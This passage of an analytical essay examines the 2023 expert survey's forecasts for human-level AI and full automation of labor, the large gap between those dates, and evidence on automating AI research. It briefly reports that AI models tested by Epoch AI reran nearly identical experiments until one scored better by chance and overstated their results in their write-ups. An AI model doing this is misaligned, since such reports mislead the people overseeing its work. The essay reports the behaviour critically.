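|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The gap's existence is more certain than its size. Respondents in the fixed-years framing gave no probability for FAOL beyond 50 years, and their median probability at 50 years was only 10%. For many of them, the year in which FAOL reaches 50% probability is therefore an extrapolation that depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

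Another set of answers suggests that the 69-year gap is too long. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and estimate how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans across all professions two years and 30 years later. The median answers were 10% and 60%. This event differs slightly from FAOL because "vastly better" does not include cost, but it is otherwise harder to achieve. Respondents with HLMI in mind apparently expected some delay before machines surpassed people in every profession, but probably not seven decades.

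### Possible explanations

The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in their wording, in the questions that came before them and in whether they mention disruption to science. The survey didn't vary these differences separately, so its results can't show how much each contributed to the gap. For example, no group received the FAOL definition without first answering questions about particular jobs. The predicted date for automating AI researchers helps somewhat, because that question shares only some features of the FAOL question.

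Grace and colleagues say that if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the question changed the answers. Framing effects can be large. In one study they cite, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the form of the question. Within the 2023 survey, the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities doubled the wait for HLMI, while the switch from all tasks to all jobs nearly quadrupled it. Calling the gap a framing effect doesn't identify which part of the question caused it.

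One possible explanation is the order of the questions. Just before they dated FAOL, respondents named a job that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Anyone who puts that job 80 years away has to put FAOL at least as far away. Naming the job may have biased the answers by focusing respondents on one memorable example, or improved them by bringing to mind hard cases that the HLMI group may have forgotten when giving its earlier dates. The question order doesn't explain why the AI researcher's job comes after HLMI, because respondents dated that job before they were asked to name a last one.

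The gap might also arise because only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. When Adamczewski reran the original analysis, FAOL reached a 20% chance in 2051, so its chance by 2047 was below 20%. The chance of HLMI by 2047, assuming no disruption, was 50%. If FAOL and HLMI are the same event, the chance of avoiding disruption until 2047 can be at most 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. For the instruction to explain the gap, respondents would have had to see at least a 60% chance of a major disruption to science within 24 years, and to include it in their FAOL answers without being prompted.

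The 2024 preprint of the survey paper adds two explanations that came from testing the questions. One is that some people read FAOL as requiring adoption, although both definitions say to think about feasibility. "Full automation of labor" does sound like an economy in which nobody works. If this explanation is right, respondents expected employers to keep paying people for decades to do work that machines did better and more cheaply. That is plausible for teachers or priests, but less so for AI researchers, whose employers compete to build better AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI R&D may be automated before most other work, partly because doing so would give a company a competitive edge.

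The preprint's other explanation is that respondents thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. This could explain a later date for FAOL, which requires machines to do every physical job as well as every mental one. But it doesn't fit the date for AI researchers, who work mostly at computers. Respondents also didn't always think physical work was especially hard to automate. They expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job by about 2035, and of the jobs they named as among the last to be automated, the largest group was "Computer and Mathematical".

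Respondents may also have thought that a job is more than its tasks. Grace and colleagues call the relationship between the two "debatable". Someone who takes a task to be work with clear instructions and a clear end might leave out much of what a researcher does, such as deciding what is worth studying or noticing a problem nobody has pointed out. Machines could then do every task anyone could specify and still be unable to replace a researcher. This narrow reading contradicts the definition of HLMI, which covers every task without exception, but people answering a 16-minute survey may not have read the definition so literally.

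This explanation fits the date for AI researchers better than adoption, physical work or question order does. It explains the full 69-year gap less convincingly, given what respondents said about the 30 years after HLMI. The gap probably has several causes, which AI Impacts could separate by randomly varying one feature of the survey at a time. For example, it could ask some people about FAOL before any particular job, or attach the no-disruption condition to both questions.

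### Whether to pool the two questions

Adamczewski considers HLMI and FAOL two ways of asking about the same thing, and combines them into one forecast. He weights the two questions equally, although more people answered the one about HLMI. He also uses the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the average.

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
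|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for a 50% chance of FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116. Switching from the average to the median affects the results, as does the pooling. The pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either question does under the original method, because the median gives less weight to the minority who put the chance near zero even for distant years.

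The main argument for pooling is that most people will remember only one date from the survey, and two separate dates let writers pick the one that suits them. Adamczewski found that seven of 20 articles citing the 2024 preprint reported either date. One gave both. The other six gave only the date for HLMI, so their readers did not learn that a similar question, about FAOL, had produced a much later date.

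Adamczewski also points out that AI Impacts already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings, even though their answers differ greatly. But those two framings clearly concern the same event. If respondents thought that automating all jobs requires more than automating all tasks, the pooled curve mixes forecasts of two different events, and its middle date of 2073 describes neither. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement.

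He recommends quoting a range instead of a single year, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Respondents disagreed much more than this range suggests. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

Pooling doesn't help with the AI researcher's job, because there was only one question about it. Whether to expect that job to be automated long after its component tasks depends on how the tasks fit together, and there is more recent evidence on this.

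### How research tasks add up to the job

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path to automation, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone.

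Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data. In earlier interviews for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), researchers also considered engineering easier to automate than generating ideas. People who hold this view would naturally expect the whole job to be automated well after the coding tasks.

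Academics in the study by Field and colleagues were more sceptical than laboratory staff about explosive growth, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. If ESPAI respondents were split the same way, the survey's shortage of industry researchers would have made its date for the AI researcher's job too late. But laboratory staff are not necessarily better judges. Some participants said that believers in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and that the companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate. Academics, meanwhile, risk looking like cranks if they take explosive growth seriously.

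The interviews show how some researchers reason, but not how common their views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Many had therefore already worked on or thought about automating research, unlike most of the ESPAI sample. The interviews are also more than a year old, and AI companies have since begun to measure how much of their research is done by AI.

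Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives one such figure, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, and say the share was 1% in March. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and outsiders have little to check it against. METR had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

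The 26% figure measures a share of the work at one company, where people still set the direction and the easiest work was probably handed over first. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't mean that Claude can do 26% of what the job requires. The remaining work can also limit what the company gains. If 26% of a project took no time and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times faster. In practice AI also speeds up work that people lead, but some steps still need a person. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

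An October 2026 test by Epoch AI measured whether AI could complete a research project without people (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, were each given 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked to invent a better training technique. They had no internet access and had to think of ideas, run the experiments and analyse the results themselves. Epoch AI compared their techniques with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

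Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustments for training time and for parts of its method that broke the rules of the task. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results, so a person would have had to check everything they reported.

Owen and Bye also conclude that carrying out ideas, not only coming up with them, remains a bottleneck. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still did not match its results. Astra did best, partially reconstructing the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments.

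This poor result shows that models which contribute a great deal under supervision can fail when they have to run a whole project, as the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also did. It doesn't show that the models are worse than a typical researcher, because the test covered only one invention and compared them with a human method that had worked well enough to publish. Many researchers with the same brief and budget would also have failed to find something as good.

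Anthropic's estimate and Epoch AI's test are therefore compatible, because the estimate measures how much work a company delegates to AI under human direction, while the test measures what AI achieves without that direction. Neither directly measures whether machines could do the AI researcher's job as the survey defines it.

AI also falls short in some ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. High scores on tests designed for AI evidently don't guarantee acceptable work on tasks from a real job.

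Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, of AI R&D within a few years. They cite some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028, at least 25 years before the survey's date for automating the whole job. They also say that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest of the work. If a few essential tasks stay hard to automate for decades, the respondents' late date could still be right, even if AI does much of the work well before then.
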